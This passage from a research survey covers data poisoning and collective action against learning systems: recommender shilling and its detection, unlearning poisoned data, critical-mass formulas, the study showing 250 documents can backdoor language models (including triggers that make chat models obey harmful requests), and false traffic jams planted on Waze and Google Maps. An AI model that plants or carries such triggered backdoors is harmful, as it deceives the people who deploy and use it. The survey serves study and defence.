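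Other researchers have also criticised the field's assumptions. *Spattack* (2025) objects that several earlier attacks require the complete history of users' activity, which outsiders rarely have. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) calls existing methods "still far from practical", but warns that researchers who test recommenders only against impractical attacks may overestimate how well those systems would resist a practical one. The 2026 group shilling study assumes much less knowledge, since its attacker learns only from the recommendations its own fake accounts receive.

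The simulations therefore show that a recommender can be sensitive to a very small number of profiles once they are in its training data. They provide much less evidence about how many fake profiles would get into that data.

### Filters that catch the wrong people

A company can try to detect fake profiles before it trains on them. Mao and colleagues tested two detectors and scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. A published detector called Catch the Black Sheep scored at most 0.22, so it usually rated fake profiles as less suspicious than real ones. A simple detector that looked for unusual combinations of items scored between 0.56 and 0.72, depending on the version of the attack and the number of fake profiles. Neither would be accurate enough for a company to delete accounts automatically.

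Even a much better detector would remove many honest users, because fake profiles are rare. Suppose a platform has a million users, 500 of them fake, and its filter catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging only 1% of honest users. It will remove 450 fake profiles and 9,995 honest ones, so about 96% of the users it removes will be honest. A stricter threshold would remove fewer honest users but let more fakes through.

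Detection can also monitor items instead of users. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) describes a method that flags sudden changes in which groups of users appear to like an item. The method needed as few as 20 to 25 ratings from each group, and the paper reported high accuracy with few false alarms. But the method also needs enough earlier ratings to establish what is normal for the item, so it can't protect a new release. A sudden change may also be genuine, as when a film wins an award or a song becomes popular with a new audience. Fans who organised to promote an old song would probably set off the same alarm.

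The honest users a filter removes are unlikely to be a random sample. The filter flags unusual behaviour, so it may remove people whose normal use is unusual, such as collectors, speakers of a minority language, or people who share an account with a child. They could still use the service, but the model would no longer learn from them.

In the film strikes where half of the horror fans withdrew their ratings, the other half lost several times as much accuracy as everybody else. A filter that discards unusual users' data would have the same effect as a data strike, except that those users never agreed to take part. The company might not notice, since the losses would fall on small groups and barely change average accuracy.

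Companies can instead keep suspicious data and limit how much any one example affects the model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a study of text summarisation, compares one such training method with other defences. But the same limit can stop the model from learning from rare honest examples. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research showing that making training less sensitive to small groups in the data can reduce both accuracy and fairness.

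Filters could also block the kind of correction Ben-Dov and colleagues propose. If a group of patients stopped telling their doctors they were "fine", they would suddenly report more pain than similar patients did before. A detector could flag this more accurate data as an attack.

### Repairing a model when some bad data stays hidden

If an attack gets past the filter, the obvious remedy is to find the bad data, delete it and retrain the model from scratch. This works if the company finds all of the bad data, but retraining a large model is expensive. Researchers have therefore developed machine unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove the influence of particular examples without full retraining. Most of this work concerns privacy, where a user asks a company to forget her data and the company knows exactly which records to remove.

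After an attack, a company may know only some of the manipulated examples in its training data. Goel and colleagues call the resulting problem corrective unlearning. The discovery rate is the fraction of manipulated examples that the company has found. The aim is to make the model's answers correct again on every input the attack affected, while keeping its accuracy on everything else, even when the discovery rate is well below 1.

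Retraining did badly on this test. When the training data contained 500 poisoned pictures, deleting some of them and retraining brought no improvement until Goel and colleagues had identified at least 80%. At that point, 100 poisoned pictures, or 0.2% of the training set, would remain. That may be enough for an attack to work, since they saw similar trends in separate tests where they poisoned only 0.2% of the data to begin with.

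When the researchers mislabelled cats and dogs, by contrast, retraining improved the model steadily as they found more of the bad labels. Schoepf and colleagues attribute the difference to regularity, their term for how much the corrupted examples have in common. If every poisoned picture has the same white patch, a few missed examples are enough to teach the model the pattern again. Random labelling errors share no pattern, so each missed error has little effect on how the model classifies other pictures.

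This matters for collective action because a planted signal is highly regular by design. If a company found and deleted most of the résumés in which freelancers had inserted a special dash, the model might still learn from the rest what the dash meant. A fraudulent campaign would benefit from the same effect.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), an existing method, worked much better against the white patches than retraining did. It finds weights that matter far more to the known bad examples than to the rest of the data, and reduces them. SSD could remove the patch's effect even when Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the poisoned pictures. The association between the patch and the false label seems to depend on a few weights, so SSD can target it. SSD did nothing to correct the confusion between cats and dogs, which involved many weights.

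SSD also damaged the rest of the model. On one image dataset, accuracy on unaffected images fell by about 9 percentage points, from 90.5%. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method and reduced the average accuracy loss in its tests from 5.68% to 1.41%. But when Schoepf and colleagues later tried Potion on random labelling errors, it seriously harmed the model.

Their own method, REM, adds spare capacity to the network, then weakens what the original part learned from the known bad examples. It next retrains the enlarged network on all the data, guiding the corrupted pattern into the spare part, which it then discards. The following results are averages over three kinds of corruption, with between 10% and 100% of the bad examples identified.

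| Repair | Corrupted pictures classified correctly | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

On these tests, REM is a considerable advance, because a company would not need to know what kind of corruption it faced. But the tests covered only image classifiers and simple kinds of corruption. Goel and colleagues point out that a real attacker might design the bad data with the repair method in mind.

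Research on other attacks has been less encouraging. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several types of poisoning on image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). The unlearning methods they tried failed to remove the effects, even with a lot of computing power, and offered little advantage over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) found that how well unlearning repaired a model varied greatly with the type of poisoning, even when the company knew which examples were bad.

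Recommenders may be easier to repair in one respect, because an online shop that already builds a new model every week can leave out bad data with little extra work. It would still have to find the data, which Mao and colleagues' results suggest is the hard part, and decide what to do about real customers' clicks on items that the attack had promoted.

Unlearning gives attackers another opening. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attack in which someone adds data that hardly affects the model, then triggers the harm by asking the company to delete part of it. Companies that take this threat seriously may become suspicious of large numbers of deletion requests, which data strikes depend on.

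### Real users and small edits

Defenders of collective action reply that fans who edit their own playlists are not like someone who invents customers. The members of the collective that Baumann and Mendler-Dünner study are real users who each add one song, and their campaign hardly affects the quality of recommendations. Quality fell considerably further when the researchers simulated a careless campaign that gained the same number of recommendations but always displaced the first relevant song on the list. When they assumed that listeners liked the promoted song as much as any other relevant suggestion, the recommender's measured performance improved.

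The comparison is good evidence that the fans' method does little collateral damage. It does not show that the method does less damage than fraud, because the careless campaign was an artificial worst case, not a real shilling attack. Low average damage is also poor evidence of good intentions, since a fraudster who promotes a single product would leave most recommendations alone too. *Spattack* considers such targeted attacks more harmful in practice than ones that degrade all recommendations, because they may go unnoticed.

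Small edits are no better as evidence, and they can make a campaign harder to detect. Mao and colleagues' simple detector did worse when there were fewer fake profiles.

The best part of the reply is that members are real people. The model may be unable to distinguish 200 fans from one firm with 200 accounts, but the company may be able to do so using other information, such as payment details or a long history of normal use. It could check that accounts belong to different people before training and then accept their data, even if they have coordinated. This would protect organised fans and honest users with unusual tastes, but it would not stop a firm from paying real people to take part or a famous artist from mobilising millions of fans.

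Checking identities also can't settle which goals are acceptable. Goel and colleagues briefly raise this problem in remarks they call speculative. They accept that manipulating training data could do good when a collective uses it against a harmful model, and that a defence against manipulation could then do harm. The company that owns the model would decide when to use that defence, and it would have at least as much reason to remove a campaign against its own conduct as one run by a fraudulent seller.

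## How many participants are needed?

Estimates of how large a group must be vary widely. In the simulated film strikes, 30% of users had to withdraw their data to halve an already small gain from personalisation. Hardt and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that collectives of "exceedingly small fractional size" can exert significant control over a platform's learning algorithm. Findings on large platforms also seem to conflict. Strikes did less harm to other users when the dataset was bigger, but *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) suggests that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to planted signals.

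Both findings can be true because data from extra users replaces the evidence that strikers withdraw, but doesn't contradict a planted signal unless it happens to contain that signal too.

The finding about larger platforms also applies only to collectives with the same share of users. Gauthier and colleagues compared such collectives on platforms of 500,000, 1 million and 2 million people. A 5% collective has 25,000 members on the smallest platform and 100,000 on the largest. The larger group has more data to pool, so it can predict its success more accurately and guarantee more in advance. But the share it needs depends on the balance of labels in everyone else's data, which need not change as a platform grows. If that balance stays the same, an organiser on the largest platform would still have to recruit four times as many people as on the smallest.

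Whether the required number of participants grows with the platform depends on how common the signal already is. In the earlier freelance example, one in 2,000 ordinary résumés contained the signal, and 400 members out of 100,000 users could guarantee 90% success. On a site with a million users, ten times as many ordinary résumés would contain it, so the same guarantee would require 4,000 members. If no ordinary résumé contained the signal, the collective would have no competing examples to outweigh, and a similar number of members might be enough on both sites.

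### Predicting success before acting

Members may take a risk when they alter their data, so they have reason to want a forecast first. The 2023 bound can't provide one because it depends on facts about all users that a collective doesn't know. Gauthier and colleagues replace those facts with estimates from the members' pooled data and subtract a margin for error.

Suppose *n* of a platform's *N* users form the collective. For each kind of input *x* that contains the signal, they calculate:

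*M*(*x*) = (*n*/*N*)(*q*(*x*) − 2*R*(*n*)) − ((*N* − *n*)/*N*)(Δ(*x*) + 2*R*(*n*) + 2*R*(*N* − *n*)) − ε/(1 − ε)

- *q*(*x*) is the share of the members' altered data that has input *x*.
- Δ(*x*) is the lead of the most common rival label over the target label for *x*, as a share of the members' original data.
- *R*(*k*) is the margin of error for an estimate from *k* people. It equals √(ln(1/δ′)/2*k*), where δ′ is a small number that depends on how much risk of a wrong forecast the group accepts and how many inputs and labels there are.
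- ε is again the learner's distance from optimal.

If *M*(*x*) is positive, the collective can expect the model to give *x* the target label. The collective's guaranteed success is the share of its altered data for which *M*(*x*) is positive, minus two further margins of error. With the settings of the experiment below, *R* is about 1.2 percentage points for 25,000 members and 0.6 points for 100,000. Halving *R* always takes four times as many members.

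The experiment used invented records of a million cars, each with a rating of Excellent, Good, Average or Poor. The collective wanted the platform to rate one type of diesel SUV as Poor. Each member changed a record to match that SUV in everything except the country of manufacture, and set its rating to Poor. The forecast was that this would take about 10% of users, but just under 5% was enough in the test.

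That is at least ten times the share that worked with résumés, mainly because this signal was common. About 7% of ordinary records already described the SUV, and 63% of those were rated Excellent and only 9% Poor. In a million records, Excellent ratings would outnumber Poor ones by roughly 38,000 among those describing the SUV, and the collective had to overcome that lead. It overcame the lead one country at a time, so success rose in steps as the group grew.

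The collective could also settle for unplanting, which here meant preventing an Excellent rating. It then only had to make the second most common rating outnumber Excellent. That rating was Good in four countries and Poor in the fifth. The collective used data from 2,000 members to find the best alternative for each country. About 3% of users were enough, compared with a forecast of, again, about 10%.

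Whether members could change the rating made a great difference. When they could change only the description of the car, a collective needed a majority of users to have much effect on Average or Poor ratings, even with a strategy that improved on Hardt and colleagues'. In the improved strategy, members without the target rating changed their records to describe a different type of car instead of leaving them alone, so that no member's data contradicted the campaign.

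A group can use this kind of forecast to confirm that it is large enough, but not to conclude that it is too small. The formula guaranteed little to a small collective even when the target was Excellent, already the most common rating for the SUV in every country. The calculation also treats members as a random sample of users. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who campaign against SUVs probably have more data on smaller cars, so their pooled data could poorly represent how others rate SUVs. The experiment set ε to 0, which assumes that the platform predicts the most common rating for each kind of car.

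### How the learning algorithm changes the answer

Real companies use more complicated methods, which can make a collective of the same size more or less influential. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) examines two such methods and finds that a collective's effective size and success depend heavily on the algorithm.

The first was distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Ordinary training reduces a model's average error, which can leave the model accurate for most people but inaccurate for a small group. DRO tries to improve results for the group the model is least accurate for, typically by giving more weight to examples the model gets wrong. A company might use it to serve minorities better.

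A collective's altered data can be hard to predict at first, so distributionally robust optimization (DRO) may give them extra weight. If a collective supplies 2% of the data and training counts each of its examples five times, its effective size is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.98), or about 9%. But recruiting more members does not always help. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Human Aspects of Machine Learning* describes the effect of a collective's size on fair learning algorithms as non-monotonic, meaning that the effect can fall as well as rise as the collective grows. A likely reason is that once the model has learned a larger group's pattern, the group's data no longer produce the worst errors and lose their extra weight.

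The second method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), is the standard way to train neural networks, adjusting them in small steps. It tends to favour simple patterns over complicated ones, and a collective can take advantage of this. For example, a dash after every 20 words is a much simpler clue to someone's skills than their job history. A collective would probably need more members if its goal required the model to learn a subtle combination of features.

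A company that adopts a method to make its model fairer may therefore unintentionally change the critical mass. An organiser who doesn't know which method the company uses has little reason to trust a figure from someone else's experiment.

### Privacy noise

Privacy protection usually makes a collective's task harder. Under differential privacy, a company trains its model so that any one person's record has only a limited effect on the result. For two datasets *d* and *d*′ that differ in one record, and any set *A* of possible models, the training method *M* must satisfy:

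Pr[*M*(*d*) ∈ *A*] ≤ exp(εₚ) · Pr[*M*(*d*′) ∈ *A*] + δ

Here εₚ is the privacy loss, which is different from the learner's ε, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding the limit that εₚ sets. Lower privacy loss means stronger protection. Ignoring δ, one record can make a given result at most about 2.7 times as likely when εₚ = 1. When εₚ = 15, the limit is over three million times, which is very weak protection.

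Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, in *Crowding Out The Noise*, studied the usual way of meeting this condition in neural networks, called DP-SGD. Each training step works as follows:

1. Calculate a gradient for every example in a batch, showing how that example would change the model.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit *C* to length *C*.
3. Add the gradients together, add random noise in proportion to σ*C*, and divide by the number of examples.
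4. Adjust the model using the result. A larger σ gives more privacy.

The limit in step 2 weakens a collective whose data would otherwise produce large gradients. In an earlier example, members could move a simple model to their target with 10% of the data because their gradient was nine times as large as the ordinary one. If the limit reduced their gradient to three times the ordinary one, they would need 25%.

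The noise then pushes the model in random directions. Solanki and colleagues measure success as *S* = −‖θ_T − θ*‖, the negative of the distance between the model after *T* steps and the collective's target, so 0 is perfect. With high probability:

*S* ≥ −(1 − η*B*)^*T* · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ − (σ*C*/*b*) · Γ · *D*

The first term is the part of the starting distance that remains. Here η is the size of each training step, and *B* grows with the collective's size and with *C*. If η*B* is 0.01, about 5% of the distance remains after 300 steps. If the collective were half as large, η*B* would be 0.005 and 22% would remain.

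The second term is the penalty for privacy. Here *b* is the smallest batch size, Γ measures how noise builds up over training, and *D* grows with the square root of the number of weights in the model. After many steps Γ approaches 1/*B*, so the penalty is roughly proportional to σ divided by the collective's size. A company that doubles the noise can therefore cancel the benefit of doubling the membership. The formula is more useful for comparisons like this than for predicting how many participants are needed, because *D* is very large for a modern network. It also assumes that members can supply new data tailored to each training step.

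The experiments used a simpler strategy, in which members added a fixed signal and changed their labels. Solanki and colleagues tested it on the freelancers' résumés, handwritten digits, small colour photographs and records of bank customers. They trained models with privacy losses of 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2.5, 5 and 15, and without privacy protection, and repeated each test with three random seeds. On all four datasets, and with several choices of *C*, the critical mass for nearly complete success increased as privacy became stronger.

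Privacy also made most of the companies' models less accurate. The table gives results with *C* set to the median length of the gradients. For résumés, accuracy is the share of individual skill decisions that were correct.

| Dataset | No privacy | εₚ = 15 | εₚ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank customers | 82% | 82% | 80% |

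Solanki and colleagues argue that a company can't use privacy to stop a collective without making its own model uncompetitive. The results on photographs support this, but for the résumés and bank records, moving from very weak to strong privacy didn't lower accuracy in one case and lowered it by two points in the other. A company that already trains with some privacy noise might be able to raise the critical mass with little loss of accuracy.

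The researchers found no specific evidence that companies use privacy to weaken collectives. A large group can still have influence under differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one record. The limit on privacy loss rises from εₚ for one record to *k* times εₚ for *k* records, so the guarantee is weak for a collective of hundreds. Members may even want some protection, because a model that reveals less about individuals makes them harder to identify.

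### What members' mistakes cost

The studies so far assume that every member follows the plan exactly. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, worked out what happens when some don't. Let α₁ be the share of data from members who follow the instructions and α₂ the share from members who make mistakes. Against an optimal learner:

*S* ≥ 1 − (α₂/α₁) · ξ₂ · Δ₂ − ((1 − α₁ − α₂)/α₁) · ξ · Δ

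The last term is the resistance from ordinary data, as in the 2023 bound. In the new middle term, ξ₂ is the fraction of the mistaken data that still contains the signal, and Δ₂ measures how strongly that data contradicts the target label.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 members in the freelance example get the instructions wrong. If they forget the signal, ξ₂ is 0 and guaranteed success falls only from 96% to about 93%. If they add the signal but all choose the same wrong skill, ξ₂ and Δ₂ are both 1, and the guarantee falls to about 27%. The bound overstates the damage, since the 600 correct résumés outnumber the 400 wrong ones and can still determine the model's prediction, but it shows why a member who contradicts the campaign does more harm than one who drops out.

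To test this, Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with 20,000 training résumés and a curly bracket after every 20 words. Some simulated members used the wrong character, put the character in arbitrary places, or did both. In some tests they also gave their résumés random labels. An attempt succeeded if the model ranked the target career first. The researchers ran every condition 15 times.

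A perfectly coordinated collective with 0.5% of résumés succeeded nearly every time. When members made mistakes in both the character and the label, success fell below 60% at the highest error rates. Mistakes in the text alone reduced success much less at that size. Using the wrong character reduced success more than misplacing the right one, especially when members chose from many wrong characters instead of a few.

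A smaller group could do better than a larger one if it made fewer mistakes. A collective with 0.25% of résumés and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate. The smaller group would have had about 45 correct résumés and the larger one about 60, so the larger group's extra mistakes must have outweighed its extra correct résumés. An organiser in that position would do better to explain the instructions again than to recruit. An app that made the change for everyone would also help, provided its instructions were right.

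These were random, independent errors on one small task. Real members might all misread the same sentence, which could do more damage. The formula can also describe a rival collective if its data replaces the mistaken data. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) gives forecasts that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others (see "Who gains and who pays when groups act?").

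### The 250-document result

The most striking evidence for a fixed number comes from security research. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs more documents to influence a larger language model. The researchers were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

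The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Larger models trained on more clean text, in proportion to their size, and some smaller models trained on half or double the usual amount.

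The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably broken, and the successful backdoors caused rises of more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

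Two smaller sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data, although the model needed more of them when they were concentrated in fewer batches. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned two chat models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required.

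This fits the theory of planted signals, because no clean document contains the trigger. The model still needs enough examples to learn the connection. Souly and colleagues suggest the model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned data, which would explain why packing the examples together made them less effective.

The backdoors were narrow, and someone who never typed the trigger would not notice them, so it does not follow that 250 people could make a language model behave however they liked. If a group wanted to change a model's answer to an ordinary question, such as whether a company treats its workers well, its documents would have to compete with all the other text on the subject in the training data. The number of documents required would probably grow with the amount of competing text. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more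 data.

The researchers also placed the documents directly in the training data, so they did not test whether a company's filters would remove them. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

Later work suggests that post-training does not always remove a backdoor, but that more complex behaviour is harder to plant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed planted behaviour through several stages of post-training. In one of its tests, a model with 4 billion parameters produced the behaviour in 1.1% of attempts after initial training and 12.5% after the final stage, though the second figure had a wide interval (1.9% to 22.4%). A model with 0.6 billion parameters produced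 it in 1.3% of attempts after the final stage. Models trained without poisoned data never produced it in the equivalent tests.

The number of documents is also different from the number of participants, since one person could write all 250.

### Required sizes compared

None of the sizes below comes from a live test. "Theory" means a size that guarantees the result under the stated assumptions, and "simulation" means that researchers trained models on data they had altered or removed themselves.

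| Lever | Learner | Goal | Size required | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Film recommender, 1 million ratings | Halve the gain from personalisation | About 30% of users | Simulation, Vincent and colleagues |
| Conscious data contribution | A small rival's recommenders and classifiers | Reach half of the large company's improvement over a baseline | 5% of users or fewer | Simulation, Vincent and Hecht |
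| Planted signal, with control of labels | Optimal learner; 0.05% of ordinary data has the signal | 90% success | At most 0.4% of data | Theory, Hardt and colleagues |
| Planted signal, with control of labels | Neural network that tags résumés | Get the target skill tag | Well under 0.5% of résumés | Simulation, Hardt and colleagues |
| Planted signal, text only | The same network | Get the target skill tag | About 1–5% of résumés, depending on the skill | Simulation, Hardt and colleagues |
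| Planted signal, half-percent collective with many mistakes | Neural network that classifies résumés | Rank the target career first | 0.5% was not enough for 60% success | Simulation, Karan and colleagues |
| Planted signal, with control of ratings | Car-rating model that predicts the most common rating | Get a common type of SUV rated Poor | About 10% guaranteed; just under 5% in the test | Theory and simulation, Gauthier and colleagues |
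| Unplanted signal, with control of ratings | The same car-rating model | Prevent an Excellent rating | About 10% guaranteed; about 3% in the test | Theory and simulation, Gauthier and colleagues |
| Planted signal, with privacy noise | Neural networks for four tasks | Nearly complete success | More than without noise, rising as privacy gets stronger | Simulation, Solanki and colleagues |
| Erased signal | Optimal learner; the signal hardly affects labels (τ = 0.001) | 90% success | About 2% of data | Theory, Hardt and colleagues |
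| One added song per playlist | Song recommender | Appear in suggestions for about 20% of playlists | 2% of playlists | Simulation, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner |
| Data poisoning with a unique trigger | Language models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | Produce gibberish after the trigger | 250 documents; 100 failed | Simulation, Souly and colleagues |

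## Have coordinated inputs moved live navigation maps?

The group sizes in the previous section come from theory or from models that researchers trained themselves. For navigation maps, there is also evidence from live services. Researchers used simulated vehicles to put false traffic jams on Waze, and an artist put one on Google Maps with a cart full of phones. The evidence about residents who file false reports is much weaker, and none of it shows that the reports kept cars away.

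### Residents' false reports

By 2014, Los Angeles drivers were following Waze through narrow residential streets to avoid Interstate 405, which carries 379,000 cars a day. Some residents talked about reporting fake crashes and jams to keep the drivers out, but the traffic was still coming months later. Rogers (2014) interviewed residents for the Associated Press article *People finding their 'waze' to once-hidden streets*. None admitted filing a false report, though most had heard that someone else had.

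The celebrity news site TMZ had also reported that residents were deceiving the app, but gave no specifics. A Gizmodo reporter could not find a resident to confirm the story (*Is It Really Possible To Trick Waze*). The evidence from Los Angeles is therefore hearsay. Residents may not have filed any false reports, so the continuing traffic doesn't prove that such reports fail.

The only first-hand account comes from Timothy Connor, a resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, whom Hendrix (2016) interviewed for the Washington Post article *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze at war*. Roadworks a few blocks away had sent several hundred extra cars an hour down Connor's street. He confirmed that Waze was directing drivers there, then posted false reports of wrecks, speed traps or other blockages on the app every rush hour.

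Connor said "It didn't do much" in the Daily Herald's reprint of the story, *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again*. Within two weeks, his reports stopped appearing on the map, apparently because Waze had detected him. Traffic eased when the roadworks ended but remained three or four times heavier than before they began.

Connor's account is good evidence that Waze stopped showing his reports, but weaker evidence that they had no effect before that. Nobody compared traffic on days with and without his reports, and he could easily have missed a small change on a street where he once counted a vehicle every two seconds. He also acted alone, so his experience can't show what a coordinated group might achieve.

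Other accounts make the practice sound more common than the evidence supports. Connor took the idea from stories about California, where neighbours had supposedly filed matching reports to make them more believable. The security expert Bruce Schneier repeated that claim in a blog post, *Waze Data Poisoning* (2016). An article excerpted on the University of Wisconsin's *Waze and Google Maps Create Traffic in Cities* page described Connor's solo effort as the work of a "coalition of grumps" in Takoma Park. Reason's *The War on Waze* said app users in both Takoma Park and Tel Aviv had reported fake accidents and speed traps. The Takoma Park accounts may all derive from Connor's two weeks of reports.

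### How passing drivers cancel a report

Waze's spokeswoman, Julie Mossler, told Rogers that coordinated false reports could not work in Los Angeles because "the next 10 people" to drive down the street would negate them. Some of those drivers would tap "Not there" when they reached the supposed crash. The rest would not need to do anything, because data from their phones would show traffic moving normally.

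Mossler gave Gizmodo two further reasons. Waze gives more weight to people who have used it for a long time, so residents who install it just to complain have little influence. It also treats users as parked if their phones aren't moving with the surrounding traffic. Residents would therefore have to drive around the block to be counted, which would add to the traffic they wanted to reduce.

These are a company's claims about its own product, but a test from the same period suggests a simpler reason for Connor's failure. Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014) found in *Exploiting Social Navigation* that reports of obstacles did not affect Waze's routes. Even a report of a traffic jam only put a notice on the map. Several notices might persuade a driver to choose another road, but Waze would keep recommending the same one. Waze now invites users to report traffic to improve routing, so traffic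 reports may now affect its routes.

Road closures are different because they do change routes. A reader commenting on Schneier's post objected to Mossler's argument on the grounds that if Waze accepts a false closure and reroutes everyone, nobody using the app will drive past to contradict it. The reader added that Waze has other ways to clear a closure. Ben Sinai and colleagues did not test false closures because the risk to real drivers was too great.

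In September 2026, an error by Google itself diverted drivers for days by showing part of the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open. From Friday to Monday, drivers followed Google Maps onto a single-track road, according to Clubic's *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*. Motorhomes, a coach and a car towing a boat met oncoming traffic with nowhere to pass, and one resident's ten-minute drive took about 45 minutes. Scotland's transport agency announced on the second day that the A9 was open, but the diversions continued.

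In May 2025, at the start of a holiday weekend, Google Maps falsely showed roads across Germany as closed. The error lasted only a few hours, according to Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* (2025). In that time, Google Maps users jammed smaller roads, while Waze and Apple Maps correctly showed traffic moving on the highways, according to TechSpot's *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed* (2025).

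Google blamed the Scottish error on a technical problem. After the German error, it said its traffic data came from public authorities, other companies and users, but did not identify the source of the mistake. There is no evidence that a campaign caused either error. Both errors show that false information on a map can divert traffic for days, and that drivers still using the open road may not correct it.

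### Ninety-nine phones in Berlin

In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video of a red handcart carrying 99 phones through Berlin while streets on Google Maps turned from green to red. He had the idea at a May Day demonstration about three years earlier, as he explained in Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). The demonstrators, who were on foot, had unintentionally made the map show a huge jam where he was standing, although there was hardly a car nearby.

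According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), Weckert's false jam appeared on Google Maps only while the cart was moving along an otherwise empty street. The map showed no jam when the cart stopped, and a single car driving past at normal speed was enough to make it show normal traffic again.

Google did not dispute the video. It replied that it loved creative uses of its map, "whether via car or cart or camel", and joked that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some regions but had not yet worked out wagons. A Google engineer had already written that he believed the stunt was possible. Other people reportedly repeated it with as few as 20 phones, so the number 99 was symbolic, not the minimum needed.

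It is less clear that the cart affected anyone's journey. Ars Electronica's *Google Maps Hack / Simon Weckert* describes the work as diverting cars to another route, but nobody published a count of diverted drivers, and the street was empty, so there were few drivers to divert. Weckert also kept the date secret to protect the Google accounts of people who had lent him phones, so outsiders can't compare his video with traffic records from that day.

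### Simulated vehicles on Waze

Two research teams tested Waze with simulated vehicles, a form of Sybil attack. Ben Sinai and colleagues simulated 15 vehicles on the campus of the Technion, a university in Haifa, Israel. This made Waze show a jam there, with traffic moving at 8 km/h. The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the vehicles stopped. During the jam, Waze changed its recommended route across the campus from a 1.5 km route taking 3 minutes to a 1.6 km route taking 4 minutes.

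The researchers chose the campus because its roads were fairly closed off, which limited the effect on other drivers. It also had many real Waze users, so the result did not depend on a deserted road. But the campus was a slow zone with far less traffic than a commuter route, so the test does not show that 15 vehicles would be enough elsewhere.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016) reported a larger set of tests in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*. On an empty road, one slow simulated vehicle was enough to make the map show a jam. They began with three roads in Texas and got the same result on 18 others in five US states and British Columbia.

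If no other vehicle passed, the jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes. Once the overall speed returned to normal, Waze removed it within 2 to 5 minutes. The jam remained throughout a 50-minute test in which three slow vehicles passed every 10 minutes while two others passed at normal speed. In the largest test, 1,000 simulated vehicles moved slowly along a Texas highway for an hour. A jam appeared after five minutes and stayed until the test ended.

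A jam on the map did not always change a driver's route. Waze recommended a detour only when it expected the detour to be faster than the congested road. A false jam on a residential shortcut might not deter drivers if the highway was even slower.

Wang and colleagues took more precautions than the Technion team. They used remote roads in the early hours and checked continuously for real Waze users within several miles. They stopped two congestion tests when someone came near. Their university's ethics board approved the study, and they reported their findings to Waze through a contact at Google.

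Because of these precautions, the two "honest" drivers in the 50-minute test were also simulated. The researchers therefore observed how Waze combined conflicting speeds, but not how it would react to hundreds of established users on a busy street.

### Outnumbering honest drivers

The simulated vehicles had two advantages over Connor. They supplied movement data, which Waze uses to measure traffic, while his reports probably did not affect routes. They were also on quiet roads, where few or no honest drivers supplied conflicting data.

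To find out how much numbers mattered, Wang and colleagues sent a slow group and a fast group past the same place and compared the speed on the map with the speeds they had chosen. Waze did not show a simple average, but gave extra weight to whichever group was larger. This formula fitted the results:

map speed = (*m* · *v* + *k* · *v*ₐ) / (*m* + *k*)

The larger group has *m* vehicles moving at speed *v*, and the smaller group has *k* vehicles. The average speed of all the vehicles is *v*ₐ.

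Suppose three vehicles drive at 5 mph along a residential street while two honest drivers pass at 25 mph. The average speed is 13 mph, but the formula gives (3 × 5 + 2 × 13) / 5, or 8.2 mph. In the tests, Waze showed a jam on this kind of street when the speed fell below about 15 mph, so the slow group would make a jam appear on the map. If twelve honest drivers pass instead of two, the formula gives 24.2 mph and no jam appears.

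This makes the tactic least useful where residents most want it. On a street with a through-traffic problem, many drivers are using the app, and a campaign would have to outweigh the accurate data they send. A street quiet enough for a few vehicles to control the app's traffic reading has little traffic to remove. If a false jam did divert most drivers, it would be easier to maintain, since fewer drivers would be left to send data that contradicts it.

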